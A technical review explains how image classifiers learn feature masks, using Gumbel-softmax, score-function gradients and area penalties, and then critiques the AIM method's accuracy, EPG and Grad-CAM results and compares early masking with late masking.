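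Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed a smooth substitute for such decisions. Verelst and Tuytelaars (2019), in *Dynamic Convolutions*, simplified it for yes-or-no masks, which they used to skip computation in unimportant parts of an image. Write a for the selector's score for one cell. The soft value of the cell is

s = σ((a + g₁ − g₂)/τ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The noise terms g₁ and g₂ come from the Gumbel distribution. A program draws each one by picking a random number u between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u). Gumbel noise has a convenient property, which is that a + g₁ − g₂ is above zero with probability exactly σ(a). Opening the cell whenever the sum is positive therefore amounts to flipping a coin with the selector's own probability.

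The straight-through trick uses a hard mask of zeros and ones in the forward pass, which computes the prediction. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, it uses the slope of the soft value instead.

In this example, an image has three cells, showing the duck's bill, its wing and the lake, and τ = 1. The table uses assumed values for the gradient at the mask, which is the rate at which the loss changes as a cell becomes more visible.

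| Cell | Score a | Noise g₁ − g₂ | Soft value | Hard mask | Gradient at the mask | Gradient at the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.82 | 1 | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| Wing | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| Lake | −1.0 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The soft value for the bill is σ(1.5) = 0.82. Its slope is s(1 − s)/τ, or about 0.15. Multiplying the slope by −0.80 gives a gradient of −0.12 for the bill's score. Training moves each score against its gradient, so the scores for the bill and the wing rise and the score for the lake falls.

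In this pass, the noise hid the wing and revealed the lake, although the signs of their scores indicated the opposite. This is useful because it makes the network try masks it would otherwise never try. The wing's score still gets a gradient even though the wing was hidden, because the gradient at the mask measures how showing the wing would change the loss. But the predictor learns nothing about wings from this pass, because it received none of the wing's pixels.

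Lowering the temperature to τ = 0.1 brings the soft values to about 1.00, 0.01 and 0.98, much closer to the hard mask. But the slope for the bill is then almost zero, while a cell right at the threshold has a slope of 2.5 instead of 0.25. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes this trade-off as low bias but high variance at small temperatures. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Chen and colleagues fix it at 0.1, whereas Verelst and Tuytelaars mostly use 1. Verelst and Tuytelaars also switch off the noise for the last fifth of training, because the finished network classifies without it. In the example, the mask without noise would show the bill and the wing and hide the lake.

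L2X needs a slightly different version because its budget is fixed. It makes k separate soft draws over all the features and keeps the largest value each feature receives. Two draws can land on the same feature, so the result can have fewer than k features. *SMILE* (2026), a model for medical diagnosis, still selects its evidence this way.

### Score-function gradients

INVASE uses an older method, the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. It never differentiates through the mask. The program draws a mask, records how well the predictor did, and makes that mask more or less likely accordingly. If f(m) is the result for mask m and q(m) is the selector's probability of drawing it, then

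gradient of E[f(m)] = E[ f(m) × gradient of log q(m) ]

For a yes-or-no cell with score a, the gradient of log q is 1 − σ(a) if the cell was open and −σ(a) if it was closed. In the example, the gradient is 0.12 for the bill, −0.60 for the wing and 0.73 for the lake. Suppose the predictor gives "duck" a probability of 0.6 from this mask. INVASE compares this probability with the one from its baseline network, which receives the whole image and gives, say, 0.9. The difference, log 0.6 − log 0.9, is −0.41. INVASE multiplies each gradient by this difference, so the scores change by −0.05 for the bill, +0.24 for the wing and −0.30 for the lake.

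The scores for the wing and the lake move in the right direction, but the bill's score falls even though showing the bill helped. All three cells share a single number, so one draw can't distinguish the helpful cells from the harmful ones. The errors average out over many draws, so the estimate is unbiased, unlike the straight-through estimate. But Jang and colleagues note that the variance grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and an image mask can involve thousands. Subtracting a baseline reduces the variance without changing the average.

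Their experiments with handwritten digits favour the soft method, with a complication. The first task was to predict the lower half of a digit from the upper half, and the second was to train a generative model. Both used yes-or-no variables and were scored by their loss, where lower is better.

| Estimator | Predicting half a digit | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Score function | 72.0 | 112.2 |
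| Gumbel-softmax, soft values | 58.5 | 105.0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, straight-through | 59.3 | 111.5 |

On the second task, using hard values in the forward pass removed nearly all of the advantage. So requiring a true yes-or-no mask can make the gradient considerably worse.

For explanation masks, the choice of method may matter less. *GCE-MIL* (2026) compares several selectors on microscope slides of tissue. A plain sigmoid with a threshold scored 0.719 on F1 (a measure of accuracy) and a Gumbel version scored 0.728, with standard deviations of about 0.05. The two differed more clearly in the gap between soft-mask and hard-mask results, which was 0.024 for the sigmoid and 0.017 for the Gumbel version.

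### Why the mask stays open

Classification loss alone does not reward the selector for hiding anything. The masked image contains no information about the label that the full image lacks, so a good enough predictor does at least as well on the training data with everything visible. Senetaire and colleagues point out that a model trained on the joint objective without a penalty can keep every feature. Verelst and Tuytelaars observe that, without a constraint, their network does best by computing every location.

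Spurious features make this worse. If most training photographs of ducks include water, masking the water raises the training loss and helps only on new images where the background is misleading.

Alshami and colleagues instead suspect that masks stay open because earlier networks applied them from the first layers to the last, and they report that AIM's top-down order produces sparse masks without a penalty. But a fully open mask is still a possible solution in any order. Senetaire and colleagues also found that a network's starting weights, or side effects of training, sometimes kept it from selecting everything, and they describe relying on this as leaving sparsity to chance. Alshami and colleagues did add a penalty for Waterbirds and TravelingBirds, where it improved performance.

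### Closing the mask

The simplest way to keep the mask small is to penalize the number of open cells, as INVASE does. Each open cell adds the same amount λ to the loss, so a cell stays open only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than λ. The size of the mask can vary between images, but λ is hard to choose, as it is for a frozen classifier. L2X avoids λ by fixing the number of open cells at k, but the user then has to decide in advance how much evidence a prediction requires.

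A target active area lies between the two. The penalty is the squared difference between the active area and the target, multiplied by a weight. Alshami and colleagues use a weight of 6 and a final target of 0.35 or 0.25. If 20 of the 49 cells in the last feature map are open, the active area is 0.408. With a target of 0.25, the squared difference is 0.158² = 0.025, and the weighted penalty is 6 × 0.025 = 0.15.

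Closing one more cell lowers the penalty by 0.036, to 0.114, so training favors closing it unless that raises the classification loss by more than 0.036. The pressure to close cells weakens as the mask approaches the target and reverses below it. With only 5 cells open, the penalty is 0.13, which pushes the network to open cells it may not need.

If training began with the final target, a fully open mask would incur a penalty of 6 × 0.75² = 3.4, which could easily outweigh the classification loss before the network had learned which cells matter. Alshami and colleagues therefore start with a target of 1.0, at which a fully open mask incurs no penalty, and lower the target after each pass through the training data.

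Verelst and Tuytelaars ran into this problem in a network with a mask in each block of layers. Matching a target for total computation is much easier than learning the task, so early in training the network met the target by running some blocks everywhere and others nowhere, and the masks stayed that way. They fixed this by keeping each block close to the target at first and gradually loosening the limits, which raised accuracy from 86.1% to 86.7% on a test of locating people's joints.

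### Dimming and speckles

Some models use mask values between 0 and 1 instead of a hard mask. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) replaces a proportion of each feature instead of removing some features completely, so gradients pass through every step. It gradually adjusts the weight of the size penalty during training and reports better results than earlier selectors.

However, the network can use soft values to get around the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the mask's values. Setting all 49 cells to 0.25 gives a penalty of 12.25, about the same as opening 12 cells and closing the other 37. If the fill value is zero, the uniform mask only darkens the picture to a quarter of its brightness. All the detail remains, and the predictor can undo the darkening by multiplying its first layer's weights by four. The network can push the penalty towards zero by dimming the picture further,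 without hiding anything.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) discourages uniform dimming by specifying how the mask values should be distributed. The target is a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.5, which puts most values near 0 or 1 and has a mean of 0.29. The method fits a beta distribution to each mask's values and penalises its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target. A uniformly dimmed mask incurs a very large penalty because its values have a standard deviation of zero, compared with 0.35 for the target.

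*EXP-CAM* (2025), which learns masks for a frozen classifier, adds up m − m² over the pixels instead. The term is zero when m is 0 or 1 and 0.19 when m is 0.25, so it discourages intermediate values. A separate area penalty controls the size of the mask.

Neither an area penalty nor a target distribution depends on where the open cells are. According to *EXP-CAM*, an area penalty alone often produces scattered speckles that are hard to interpret. The usual remedy is to penalise total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values. Four open cells in a two-by-two block have 8 borders with closed cells, while four isolated ones have 16, so the block's penalty is half as large. Formby and colleagues square the differences, which gives the same ratio for masks of zeros and ones.

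A total variation penalty can't prevent dimming, because a uniform mask has no differences between neighboring pixels to penalize. It also works best when the evidence forms compact regions, so it suits a photo of one duck better than one of a flock of distant birds.

These pressures all control the mask's size and shape, but none makes it select the duck rather than the lake. If a small patch of water is enough to predict "waterbird" in training, a mask that shows only that patch can keep the classification loss and every penalty low.

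### Masks that save computation

AIM takes its method of producing masks from networks built for speed. Verelst and Tuytelaars worked with residual networks, in which each block computes a correction F(X) and adds it to its input X. They attach a small selector to each block, which outputs a mask G, so the block computes

X + G ⊙ F(X)

Where G is zero, the program skips the calculation of F. On the joint-location task, a network with half the usual computational budget processed 48 images per second with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 30 images per second and 88.1% at the usual budget. With a quarter of the budget, it processed 67 images per second with 87.5% accuracy.

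Verelst and Tuytelaars suggest that maps of where the network computes could also explain its output, since most of the computation fell on people and other objects of interest. But such a map is weaker evidence than AIM's mask, because X still passes through unchanged where G is zero, a bypass that AIM doesn't have. Even though the network computes less on the lake, later layers can still use the features that earlier layers computed there.

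The same is true of the masks that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) use in *Content-Adaptive Downsampling in Convolutional Neural Networks* to decide which regions keep their full resolution. Without a penalty, the network could choose full resolution everywhere, so they penalized the squared distance between the proportion kept at full resolution and a target. On street scenes, where the task is to label every pixel, the learned masks cut computation by about 35%, and the score fell only from 0.776 to 0.775. Masks from a simple edge detector, which has no information about classes, also improved the balance of computation and accuracy, so a region can benefit from extra computation without being the evidence for a label.

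### Joint training without a selector

A classifier can also learn to explain its predictions without choosing a mask. *One For All*, which Naouar, Vogt and colleagues presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2025, describes a vision transformer that outputs two scores per patch for each class, one for when the patch is visible and one for when it is hidden. The difference between the two scores estimates the patch's Shapley value. The model sums these differences and converts the totals into class probabilities, so it computes each prediction directly from the explanation.

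Training combines three losses with equal weight. The first is the ordinary classification loss on the full image. For the second, the model has to predict the correct label with a random selection of patches hidden. The third compares two predictions for the same partly hidden image, one computed from the full image's scores and the other from the masked image's own scores, and penalises any disagreement, averaged over 32 masks. Without this third loss, the scores would have to add up to a good prediction for the full image, but they wouldn't have to show how hiding a patch changes that prediction.

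On nine medical datasets, the model averaged 88.5% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the same architecture trained only to classify. On individual datasets, the difference ranged from a gain of 2.0 points for retina photographs to a loss of 2.5 for breast ultrasound. The explanations also scored higher than plain gradients and attention weights on all nine datasets in a test that adds or removes patches in order of importance. For blood cells the score was 65.4, against 36.5 for gradients, but for retina photographs the lead was only 20.3 to 18.3. Plain gradients and attention weights are weak baselines, and Naouar and colleagues did not compare the explanations with RISE or Grad-CAM.

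At inference, the model receives the whole image, and every patch contributes to the answer. The transformer also mixes information between patches before they are scored, so a high score for one patch may partly reflect evidence from another.

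## AIM: masking feature maps from the top down

AIM uses the masks that Verelst and Tuytelaars designed to save computation, but applies them more strictly. It sets the features at a closed cell to zero instead of passing them through unchanged, so the final classifier receives nothing from that position. Alshami and colleagues start from an earlier finding that networks that rely on spurious features still learn genuine ones, meaning features that lie on the object and are specific to its class. They conjecture that a network forced to pick a few places before classifying will pick the features that generalise best, and that these will be the genuine ones.

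### One image through the network

Suppose the image is the duck on the lake and AIM adds its masks to ConvNeXt-tiny, an ordinary classifier that serves as the backbone. The backbone first processes the whole photograph unmasked. Its four stages, numbered 0 to 3, produce grids of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 positions.

AIM then works backwards from the smallest grid. This top-down order comes from Feature Pyramid Networks, an object-detection architecture. Late feature maps carry more information about what is in the picture, and early ones show more precisely where it is, so a pyramid combines the two. The user chooses where the top-down pathway stops. AIM [2] stops at stage 2 and uses the 7-by-7 and 14-by-14 grids, while AIM [1] continues to stage 1 and adds the 28-by-28 grid. The second number in a name like AIM [2, 25%] is the final target for the active area.

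Write x_ℓ for the input to backbone stage ℓ and S_ℓ(x_ℓ) for the feature maps it produces. Two branches process these maps. The first is the mask estimator M, which is AIM's selector and gives every position a score:

A_ℓ = M(S_ℓ(x_ℓ))  (1)

M is a small convolutional network with one three-by-three layer and three residual blocks. It then averages its features over the whole grid and attaches the average to every position, so the score for a patch of lake also depends on what the rest of the photograph contains. A Gumbel-softmax step G turns the scores into zeros and ones:

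B_ℓ = G(A_ℓ)  (2)

The second branch, T_ℓ, prepares the features for merging. It gives every stage the same number of values per position, applies a three-by-three convolution and normalises the result. AIM then multiplies the prepared features by the mask:

O_ℓ = T_ℓ(S_ℓ(x_ℓ)) ⊙ B_ℓ  (3)

AIM [2] merges the stages by copying each cell of the masked 7-by-7 grid into a two-by-two block and adding the result to the masked 14-by-14 grid. A cell in the sum is guaranteed to be zero only where both masks are closed, so the merged mask, which is the one a person would inspect, is the union of the masks from the separate stages.

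This makes the merged mask larger than the target for each stage. For example, if the stage 3 mask opens 12 of its 49 cells, which become 48 of 196 after enlargement, and the stage 2 mask opens 49 of 196, each mask is at or just under a 25% target. If 30 of the open cells coincide, the merged mask has 48 + 49 − 30 = 67 open cells, or 34% of the grid. With three stages, masks that each meet a 25% target could open three quarters of the grid if none of their open cells coincided.

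Each stage also has its own classifier f_ℓ, which predicts the class from that stage's masked features before any merging. A final classifier does the same with the merged features O_final, and its output is the network's answer:

ŷ^(ℓ) = f_ℓ(O_ℓ)  (4)

ŷ^final = f_final(O_final)  (5)

The stage classifiers are for training. Each has its own classification loss, so the coarse 7-by-7 mask must leave enough visible to identify the bird without the finer grid.

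### The loss, the training and the cost

Tightening the masks is optional. If r_i is the share of open cells in the mask at stage i and τ_i is the current target, the penalty at that stage is

L_masks,i = (r_i − τ_i)², where r_i = open cells / all cells  (6)

and the total loss is

L_total = λ Σ L_masks,i + Σ L_cls,i  (7)

Both sums run over the stages from the smallest grid to the last one used, L_cls,i is the classification loss at stage i, and λ is 6. The formula has no separate term for the final classifier, so the last classification term presumably covers it. Alshami and colleagues describe one schedule in which the target falls from 100% over the first 100 of 200 passes through the training data and then stays fixed.

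Every backbone starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet. For ConvNeXt-tiny, training converged only with a learning rate of 0.000007 for the backbone, compared with 0.01 for the new top-down pathway. This backbone probably changes little, so the masks mostly select among features it had already learned from ImageNet. The ResNet backbones use a learning rate of 0.001 and can change much more.

ConvNeXt-tiny needs 4.5 billion arithmetic operations (GFLOPs) per image. AIM [2] raises this to 4.6 and AIM [1] to 5.2, and the parameter count grows from 28.0 million to 29.9 or 30.7 million. For ResNet-50, computation rises from 4.1 to 4.4 or 5.1 GFLOPs, an increase of about a quarter for the larger version. Closed cells don't reduce computation, because the backbone processes the whole image before AIM computes the masks.

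### Accuracy

The table gives accuracy in percent for ConvNeXt-tiny with and without AIM. The Waterbirds columns show worst-group accuracy. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Model | Waterbirds-100% | Waterbirds-95% | TravelingBirds | CUB-200 | ImageNet100 | Hard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 39.6 | 81.6 | 59.5 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 96.2 |
| AIM [1, 25%] | 73.6 | 91.2 | 77.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 | 97.1 |
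| AIM [1, 35%] | 77.1 | 90.7 | 71.5 | 88.2 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| AIM [2, 25%] | 74.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 96.8 |
| AIM [2, 35%] | 78.1 | 92.3 | 71.0 | 88.5 | 90.7 | 97.1 |

The gains are large where the training backgrounds are misleading and small elsewhere. The rise from 39.6% to 78.1% on Waterbirds-100% is the most surprising, because neither the labels nor the area penalty favors the bird over the water there. The pretrained features are a likely source of the bias toward the bird, since ImageNet includes many kinds of birds.

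The results for other backbones fit this explanation. With ResNet-101, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100% rises only slightly, from 36.5% to 38.1% or 38.8%. With ResNet-50, it rises from 41.3% to 52.2% in one setting, with a standard deviation of 9 points, and falls to 40.1% in another. AIM therefore can't be relied on to find the bird when each type of bird always appears against the same type of background in the training data.

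Both ResNets also improve with AIM on the other bird datasets. ResNet-50 gains about 5 or 6 points on Waterbirds-95%, 14 or 15 on TravelingBirds and 2 or 3 on CUB-200. The largest gain is ResNet-101's on TravelingBirds, from 19.5% to 45.1%, but its baseline looks too weak. The smaller ResNet-50 reaches 50.2% there without AIM and also beats ResNet-101 on CUB-200, 81.3% to 76.4%. A larger network of the same family would normally do at least as well, so part of the gain may come from a poorly trained baseline.

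Alshami and colleagues also list results for methods that use more information than class labels, which are all AIM needs. On Waterbirds-95% with ResNet-50, a loss that compensates for the rarity of mismatched birds reaches 91.4% worst-group accuracy, against 77.3% for AIM. AIM reaches 92.7% with ConvNeXt, but that is a stronger backbone. A method guided by text prompts scores 76.5% on Waterbirds-95%, slightly below AIM with ResNet-50, but does better than AIM on Waterbirds-100%, with 56.7% against 52.2%. On TravelingBirds with ResNet-101, a model trained on named concepts reaches 58.4%, against 45.1% for AIM.

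The abstract also names ImageWoof, a set of ten similar dog breeds, among the datasets used for validation, but the tables contain no results for it.

### Where the heat maps fall

Alshami and colleagues report these EPG scores, in percent, for each network's Grad-CAM maps:

| Model | Waterbirds-100% | Waterbirds-95% | TravelingBirds | CUB-200 | ImageNet100 | Hard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
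| ConvNeXt-tiny | 57.2 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 68.3 | 91.4 | 36.6 |
| AIM [1, 25%] | 60.1 | 77.1 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 91.5 | 38.8 |
| AIM [1, 35%] | 57.2 | 63.0 | 72.6 | 55.0 | 89.1 | 33.2 |
| AIM [2, 25%] | 58.0 | 75.0 | 85.0 | 75.2 | 92.8 | 40.1 |
| AIM [2, 35%] | 68.5 | 71.7 | 77.7 | 62.5 | 91.8 | 33.6 |

AIM's EPG score is above the baseline on all six datasets with a 25% target, but below it in seven of twelve cases with a 35% target. Accuracy rose in all seven of those cases, so better accuracy did not depend on a better EPG score.

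The paper's text gives larger EPG gains than its results table for two datasets and a smaller gain for a third. It reports about 30% for Waterbirds-100%, where the best setting gains 11.3 points, and nearly 3 points for ImageNet100, where the table shows 1.4. For Waterbirds-95% it reports about 6%, but the best gain is 8.8 points. The conference version by Alshami and colleagues has the same main results table and the same discrepancies. The abstract on its conference listing page still claims EPG gains of up to 37%, a figure no longer in the paper's own abstract.

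A more detailed experiment on Waterbirds-95% varied the target for the active area. Its baseline had a worst-group accuracy of 79.6% and an EPG score of 63.5%.

| Final target | AIM [1] accuracy | AIM [1] EPG | AIM [2] accuracy | AIM [2] EPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.2 | 84.3 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| 15% | 92.2 | 81.7 | 93.3 | 62.3 |
| 20% | 91.5 | 73.0 | 93.5 | 57.4 |
| 25% | 91.7 | 74.2 | 93.2 | 72.1 |
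| 30% | 91.4 | 59.0 | 92.9 | 49.0 |
| 35% | 91.1 | 56.1 | 92.6 | 45.8 |
| 40% | 90.7 | 41.7 | 91.9 | 53.8 |

For AIM [1], loosening the target from 10% to 40% halves the EPG score but lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points. Simple geometry could explain much of the fall in EPG. Suppose a bird fills 20% of the frame and the heat map spreads its weight evenly over the open cells. If the open area is 10% of the frame and lies entirely on the bird, the EPG score is 1. If the open area covers the whole bird, the score is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 at 25% of the frame and 0.5 at 40%. The AIM [1] scores roughly follow this pattern. The AIM [2] scores vary erratically, which suggests that single figures are unreliable.

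Alshami and colleagues argue that a network that learns the wrong mask will have a low EPG score and lower accuracy. The 40% setting of AIM [1] is a counterexample. More than half of its Grad-CAM weight falls outside the bird, yet it classifies 90.7% of the hardest group correctly, far more than the baseline. If it relied mainly on the background, it would get most of these images wrong. So either Grad-CAM doesn't accurately show what the network uses, or the open background cells contain information about the bird that reached them through their receptive fields. In both cases, EPG is a poor measure of whether the network relies on the bird.

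### Top-down and bottom-up masks

Alshami and colleagues first tried applying the masks in the opposite order. In this bottom-up version, each mask covers the output of one backbone stage, and the next stage receives only what the mask leaves. They removed the skip connections that Verelst and Tuytelaars use, since these would have restored the hidden features. The early masks are therefore computed before the network has recognised much, and later layers cannot recover what those masks remove.

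Training was unstable. On CUB-200, masks at three stages gave 72.8% accuracy with a 25% target and 67.5% with a 35% target, with standard deviations of about 8.5 points. Masks at only the last two stages gave 82.5% and 84.0% for the same targets. A single mask at the last stage gave 86.2% and 87.0%, close to the unmasked network's 86.8% in this comparison, and focused well on the bird. AIM reached 88.6% to 88.8%.

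On Waterbirds-95%, the comparison also includes the active area:

| Model | Worst-group accuracy | EPG | Active area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up, 25% target | 85.6 | 29.3 | 100% |
| AIM [1], 25% target | 92.2 | 77.1 | 17.7% |
| Bottom-up, no target | 87.4 | 24.7 | 100% |
| AIM [1], no target | 89.5 | 43.4 | 71.5% |

The bottom-up masks stayed completely open even under the area penalty. AIM's masks closed somewhat without the penalty, which supports the idea that the top-down order helps. But they hid only 28.5% of the grid, and their EPG score was well below the baseline's 68.3%. The sparse, focused masks in the paper's main examples come from a network trained with the penalty.

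Some of the accuracy gains in the table may not come from masking. The bottom-up networks hide nothing, yet their worst-group accuracy is 4 to 6 points higher than the 81.6% of plain ConvNeXt-tiny. AIM without a target reaches 89.5%, about three quarters of the way from the baseline to its result with a target. The standard deviations are around 4 points, so some of this may be noise. The extra layers and losses might also help by themselves. Keeping the top-down pathway but fixing every mask fully open would test this, but none of the ablations (experiments that remove or change one component at a time) does so.

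AIM's top-down order makes training stable but reduces interpretability. In a bottom-up network, closing a cell keeps its features from reaching any later layer. AIM closes cells only after the backbone has combined information from across the image, so its masking is somewhat less strict.

### Other ablations and conflicting numbers

AIM may not need a separate mask at every stage, and a single mask would be easier to read than a union of two or three. When Alshami and colleagues used only the 7-by-7 mask, enlarged for the finer grids, accuracy on CUB-200 fell by at most 0.6 points. They suspect that coarse masks would do more harm on datasets with misleading backgrounds, because a coarse cell at the edge of a bird also covers some background, but they report this test only for CUB-200.

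They also removed each stage's classification loss and concluded that these losses play a critical role. The ConvNeXt results do not support this. Without the losses, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-95% rose in all six settings, for example from 90.1% to 93.2% for AIM [2, 25%]. Accuracy on CUB-200 fell in five of six settings, but never by more than 0.4 points.

The ResNet-50 results for the same experiment almost certainly contain a copying error. They show a drop on Waterbirds-95% from 91.3% to 77.7% when the losses are removed, but the three worst-group figures with the losses (91.31, 90.1 and 89.3) and their standard deviations are identical to those for ConvNeXt AIM [1]. Elsewhere in the appendix, ResNet-50 with AIM [2, 25%] and the losses scores 76.0%, which would mean that removing the losses made little difference.

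Several EPG scores also conflict. For AIM [1, 25%] on CUB-200, the extended results give 76.8%, but the experiment on stage losses gives 58.5% for what appears to be the same model. For AIM [2, 25%], the figures are 75.2% and 60.3%. The baseline is 68.3%, so AIM clearly improves localisation on CUB-200 in the extended results but worsens it in the stage-loss experiment. On Waterbirds-95%, AIM [2, 35%] scores 71.7% in the main results and 45.8% in the ablations. The accuracy gains on Waterbirds-95% are more trustworthy, since the ConvNeXt figures vary by only a few points between experiments and always exceed the baseline.

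### Off-centre birds and human judgements

Most birds in CUB-200 are near the middle of the photograph, so a network could get a good EPG score by always opening the central cells. To check for this, Alshami and colleagues cropped the test images around points away from the centre. Accuracy fell from 87.9% to 77.0% for ConvNeXt-tiny and from about 88.5% to between 79.1% and 79.3% for the AIM variants. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because a crop can leave little more than the bird's legs.

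AIM kept its small lead, and in the published examples the masks moved with the birds, but the test measured only accuracy. A network whose masks were biased towards the centre could still classify many of these images, especially if the remaining open cells contained information from their surroundings. An EPG score for the cropped images, or the share of open cells that fall on the bird, would have tested the masks more directly.

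In a second check on centre bias, the mask estimators started from weights that emphasised the edges of each filter. Accuracy on CUB-200 was 88.8%, compared with 88.7% for the usual random weights, so accuracy doesn't depend much on the starting weights. This check has the same limitation as the first.

Alshami and colleagues also ran an online study with 107 people and 100 images from Waterbirds-100%. Each person saw 25 of the images, with two Grad-CAM maps beside each one in random order, one from plain ConvNeXt and one from the AIM version. Participants had to choose the map that "more accurately and clearly focuses on the main object in the image", with less emphasis on irrelevant areas. They chose the AIM map in 70.7% of 2,675 comparisons.

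A binomial test gave a probability below 0.00001 that a preference this strong would arise by chance. The test treats the choices as independent, but each person made 25 of them and about 27 people judged each image, so the true uncertainty is larger. The preference is strong enough that it would probably remain significant under a stricter analysis.

Participants judged where the heat was, so the study is essentially a human version of the EPG test. It is not evidence of faithfulness, because participants couldn't know what either network had used. They also compared Grad-CAM maps, not AIM's masks, so the study can't show whether people find the masks helpful.

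### "What you see causes what you get"

This phrase is accurate in a narrow sense, because a closed cell adds nothing of its own to the features the final classifier receives, a property no post-hoc map has.

People see the mask laid over the photograph, though, and naturally take it to show which pixels the model used. AIM doesn't guarantee this stronger claim, because features at an open cell may carry information from pixels under the closed ones. The mask estimators also have access to the whole image, so the mask itself could encode the label.

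Even an accurate mask is a limited explanation. It marks cells as open or closed without ranking them, so if a duck's bill and wing are both visible, it doesn't show which one the network relied on. AIM also produces only one merged mask per image, whichever class a person asks about, while Grad-CAM can produce one map for "duck" and another for "goose".

This may be why the evaluation relies on Grad-CAM, but the choice is awkward for a paper that presents AIM as an alternative to post-hoc interpretability methods. The EPG scores are weak evidence about AIM unless Grad-CAM is accurate enough to judge it, and if Grad-CAM is that accurate, it could also explain the plain network. Alshami and colleagues had both the masks and the bird outlines, so they could have avoided the problem by measuring how much of each mask lies on the bird.

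They did repeat the measurement with two other attribution methods on Waterbirds-95%. The EPG score rose from 46.2% to 76.8% with Guided Grad-CAM and from 31.3% to 51.9% with Guided Backpropagation. These are the two methods whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's upper layers, so these gains add little independent support.

The most direct test would be a sufficiency test, which would cover the pixels outside the merged mask and rerun the whole network. The paper reports no such test, no deletion or insertion scores for the masks, and no test for label encoding.

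*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) points out that deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. A mask of zeros and ones has just two ranks, so to be scored this way AIM would need a rule for ordering the cells within each group. Alternatively, a simpler test could hide or reveal the whole region at once. The paper's method trains a network to rank the pixels for a frozen classifier and optimises the two scores directly. The paper cites AIM as an example of a built-in explanation but does not test it.

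Formby and colleagues come closer to what is missing, with masks that hide parts of the image itself and have graded values, which allow a finer ranking. They report insertion and deletion scores for the masks themselves, along with accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds. Their model is designed differently from AIM, so its results don't carry over. Other researchers could run the same tests on AIM if they had the trained networks, but Alshami and colleagues' project page lists the code only as "coming soon".

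## Where the mask is applied: input, tokens or deep features

AIM masks feature-map positions after the backbone has processed the whole image. A designer could instead mask pixels before the image enters the network, or mask tokens inside a vision transformer. This choice determines whether the mask limits the information that reaches the classifier or only the positions that information comes from.

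### How much of the image reaches one position

ResNet-50 turns a 224-by-224 image into a 7-by-7 grid, and it is natural to read each position as a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The receptive field is much larger than that. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width r for a network in which layer l has filters of width kₗ and a stride of sₗ, the stride being the distance a filter moves at each step:

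r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁

The strides of successive layers multiply, so late layers widen the receptive field most. A three-by-three filter adds 2 pixels to the field's width if it works directly on the image, and 64 if it works on a grid that earlier layers have shrunk by a factor of 32 in each dimension.

In ResNet-50, each position in the final feature map has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. Even the top-left position's field extends to pixel 243, past the far edge, so all 49 positions can draw on every pixel. If a mask removes all but the one over a duck's bill, that position may still carry information about the lake.

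The receptive field is 1,027 pixels wide in ResNet-101 and 212 in the older VGG-16. Among the architectures compared in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), VGG-19 had the smallest average receptive field, which still covered about 70% of the image.

These figures describe what can influence a position. Luo and colleagues found that in a convolutional network, pixels near the centre of the receptive field have the most influence, so the features at the duck's position probably contain more information from the water touching it than from the far shore. Transformers have no such built-in bias towards nearby pixels.

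Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested the leakage directly in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They studied networks that compare each deep position with learned examples, called prototypes, and draw a box around the best match as the explanation. They altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, to weaken the match inside it. These changes could not weaken the match if the box contained all the evidence. In one published example the match weakened by 75%, and in others the box moved. Networks built on VGG-16 did better, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to its narrower receptive field.

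The experiment used a search for the most damaging changes, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary background matters. Training the network to give similar matches with and without the surroundings reduced the problem but made training about 40% slower.

### Early and late masking with the same masks

Write h for the backbone, g for the final classifier, m for a mask over the pixels and m′ for the same mask shrunk to the size of the feature grid. Early masking computes

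y = g(h(x ⊙ m))

and late masking computes

y = g(h(x) ⊙ m′)

A late mask is applied after the backbone has already mixed information from the hidden pixels into the positions that stay open. An early mask prevents this because the backbone never receives those pixels.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, compared the two using the same masks. The masks came from a separate network trained on human-drawn outlines of birds, so neither classifier had to learn to locate the bird. They trained the classifiers on CUB-200 and tested them on birds of the same 200 species pasted onto new backgrounds, a test set now known as Waterbird200. The table gives accuracy in percent after fine-tuning the whole network.

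| Network | No mask | Late mask | Early mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.0 |
| ViT-B, class and patch tokens | 68.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |
| ViT-B, patch tokens only | 67.7 | 84.5 | 89.2 |

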